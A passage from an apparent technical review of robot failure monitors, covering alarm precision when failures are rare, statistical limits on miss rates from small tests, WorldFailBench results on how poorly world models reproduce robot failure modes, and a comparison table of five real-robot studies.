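With 20 failures, about five of every six alarms are false. Detecting every failure would raise precision only to 17% (20 true alarms among 118), while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 27%. Precision of 50% would require a false alarm rate of about 1.8%, and conformal prediction can guarantee a limit that low only with at least 54 successful attempts in the calibration set.

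The same calculation applies to published results. In the data-centre test by Ward and colleagues, the best score detected 95.1% of failures and raised false alarms on 12.1% of normal runs. Nine of the 16 test recordings were failures, so about 91% of alarms would be correct with that mix. In 1,000 missions with 20 failures, the same rates would give about 19 true alarms and 119 false ones, so about 14% of alarms would be correct.

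Labelling errors also matter more when failures are rare. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well world models reproduce robot failures, used two AI models to judge from video whether attempts succeeded. The models agreed on 90.1% of attempts, and an expert settled the rest. In a random sample of the labels they agreed on, 97% matched human judgement.

That is good for most purposes. But if a similar process wrongly marked 3% of 980 successes as failures, it would add about 29 false failures to the 20 real ones. A perfect monitor would flag none of those 29, so it would appear to miss 59% of failures. A second person should therefore check at least the attempts on which the monitor and the label disagree.

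### Thirty detections without a miss

A detector that catches all 30 unseen failures in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching all 30 is $(1-m)^{30}$. The largest miss rate for which this chance is at least 5% is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

If a detector catches all 30 failures in a test, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of failures approximates this limit. Ruling out miss rates above 1% would take 299 failures, all of them caught.

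Tests on real robots are often small. The Sentinel monitor caught all 10 failures in a test where a robot pushed a chair under a table, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. If a test of 30 failures contains three kinds with 10 examples each, the same limit applies to each kind.

Recording more examples of the same kinds of failure does little to show how a detector will handle a new kind, because the sample size for that question is the number of kinds held out. If a detector reliably catches all of five held-out kinds, and those five are a random sample of every kind the robot could meet, then by the same formula, with 5 in place of 30, it could still miss up to 45% of kinds. The true figure could be even higher, because engineers tend to record failures that happen often or are easy to notice, so the recorded kinds are not a random sample.

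### Failures generated by a world model

If collecting hundreds of real failures takes too long, researchers could run a policy inside a world model and use the generated failures as test cases. This would work only if the policy fails there in the same ways as in reality. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and their colleagues tested whether it does by running the same policies from matching starting scenes in a reference environment and in up to seven world models. The reference was either a conventional simulator (6,500 attempts over 30 tasks) or a real G1 humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes (400 attempts).

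Policies can fail through bad planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, or through bad execution, such as dropping the right one. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the world models' estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Rerunning the policies in the simulator itself changed the frequencies by only 6 points, so chance explains little of the error.

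The world models also placed failures at the wrong stage of a task. When one policy had to sort blocks by size, 66% of its attempts in the simulator failed while grasping the small block and 16% while placing a block. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. These errors occurred even when the overall success rate was accurate. The model that best reproduced differences in success rate between policies had a correlation with the simulator of 0.60 for those differences but only 0.05 for the stage of failure. Rerunning the simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90.

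The last comparison concerned small changes that turn success into failure. The researchers found 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in RoboTwin where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They remeasured those rates with new attempts so that a lucky first run would not distort the comparison. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world models predicted too small a difference. For example, when a bottle was turned from −60° to −80°, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

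These errors would distort a test of failure detectors. A detector that raised an alarm at −80° would be right every time in the simulator, but many of its alarms would count as false in a world model where the policy still succeeded. Generated attempts would also contain the wrong mix of failures, so the average detection rate could be wrong even if each failure looked realistic.

The evidence from the real robot is weaker. Average errors in the type of failure ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points across six world models, but *WorldFailBench* does not include repeated real runs that would show how much of this error is due to chance. It also does not test small scene changes on the G1.

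In a long generated attempt, the policy acts on predicted images, and errors can build up. A runtime monitor can instead compare each prediction with a new camera image and treat a large error as a warning, so these results do not show that world models make poor monitors. The results are more worrying for systems such as UNISafe, which reject actions based on where the world model predicts they will lead.

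### What the tests on real robots covered

The table compares five tests on real hardware. "Unseen" describes what the monitor had not learned as a labelled failure.

| Study | Robot and setting | Trials | What was unseen | Did detection run live? | Source of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Four-legged Spot, gauges in an office and an industrial site | 135 test videos | Glare, shadow and blur | No, apart from an office demonstration without error rates | Sorted videos; a human observer for timing |
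| Ward and colleagues | Two-armed robot, cables in a data centre | 16 test recordings | All failures, mainly dropped cables | No | Annotators, not named |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Laboratory manipulation | Six tasks, roughly 80 attempts each | All failures | Competing methods ran on replays; VLA-FAIL is fast enough to run live | Outcome at the end of each attempt |
| Sirius-Fleet | Tabletop manipulation | 10 tasks over three rounds | New mistakes, not counted separately | Yes | Operator's interventions |
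| UNISafe | Franka arm, Jenga tower | 50 replayed action sequences | Unfamiliar transitions; collapses were already known | Yes, as a filter on each action | Whether the tower fell |

The two live tests came closest to ordinary use, but neither gives a separate detection rate for unseen failures. None of the five tests checked whether a detector trained on some kinds of failure could catch a dangerous kind left out of its training, and none measured false alarms and missed failures over months of routine work.

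A field record of that sort would have to include missions without alarms, because the miss rate can't be calculated from alarms alone. In the example with 20 failures per 1,000 missions, the monitor raises 116 alarms and misses 2 failures among the other 884 missions. A random check of 100 of those 884 missions has a 79% chance of including neither missed failure.

Unseen failures accumulate even more slowly. If 4 of every 20 failures are unseen, it takes about 15,000 missions to collect 59 of them. That is the number needed to rule out a miss rate above 5% if the monitor catches every one. A robot that completes 50 missions a day would need about 10 months. Ten such robots could do it in one month, leaving less time for worn parts or changed surroundings to affect the result.
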